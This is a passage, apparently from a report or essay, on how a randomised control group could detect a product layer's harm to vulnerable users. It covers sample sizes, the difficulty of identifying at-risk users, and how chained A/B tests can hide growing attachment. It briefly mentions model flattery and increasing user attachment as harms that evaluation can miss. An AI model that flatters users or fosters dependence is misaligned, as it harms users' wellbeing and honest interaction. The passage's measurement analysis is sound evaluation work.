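Harm to a vulnerable minority is easy to miss in such a comparison. Suppose selection lowers wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations for 2% of users and doesn't affect the rest. The average effect is 0.004 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 490,000 people in the random group. If the company looks only at vulnerable users, it needs 196 of them in the random group, which means about 9,800 people in that group overall. The company would have to decide beforehand who counts as vulnerable and identify them without inferring people's weaknesses from their chats. It could ask volunteers to answer a short questionnaire, though the people most at risk may be the least likely to volunteer.

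A lasting random group would also catch slow changes that ordinary A/B tests miss. Meta compared each new version with the one already in production. If every version made people slightly more attached than the last, each test would show only the latest small increase in attachment, because the control group would already have been affected by the earlier versions.

The comparison shows only what the layer adds, so flattery that the model writes by default reaches both groups and goes unmeasured.
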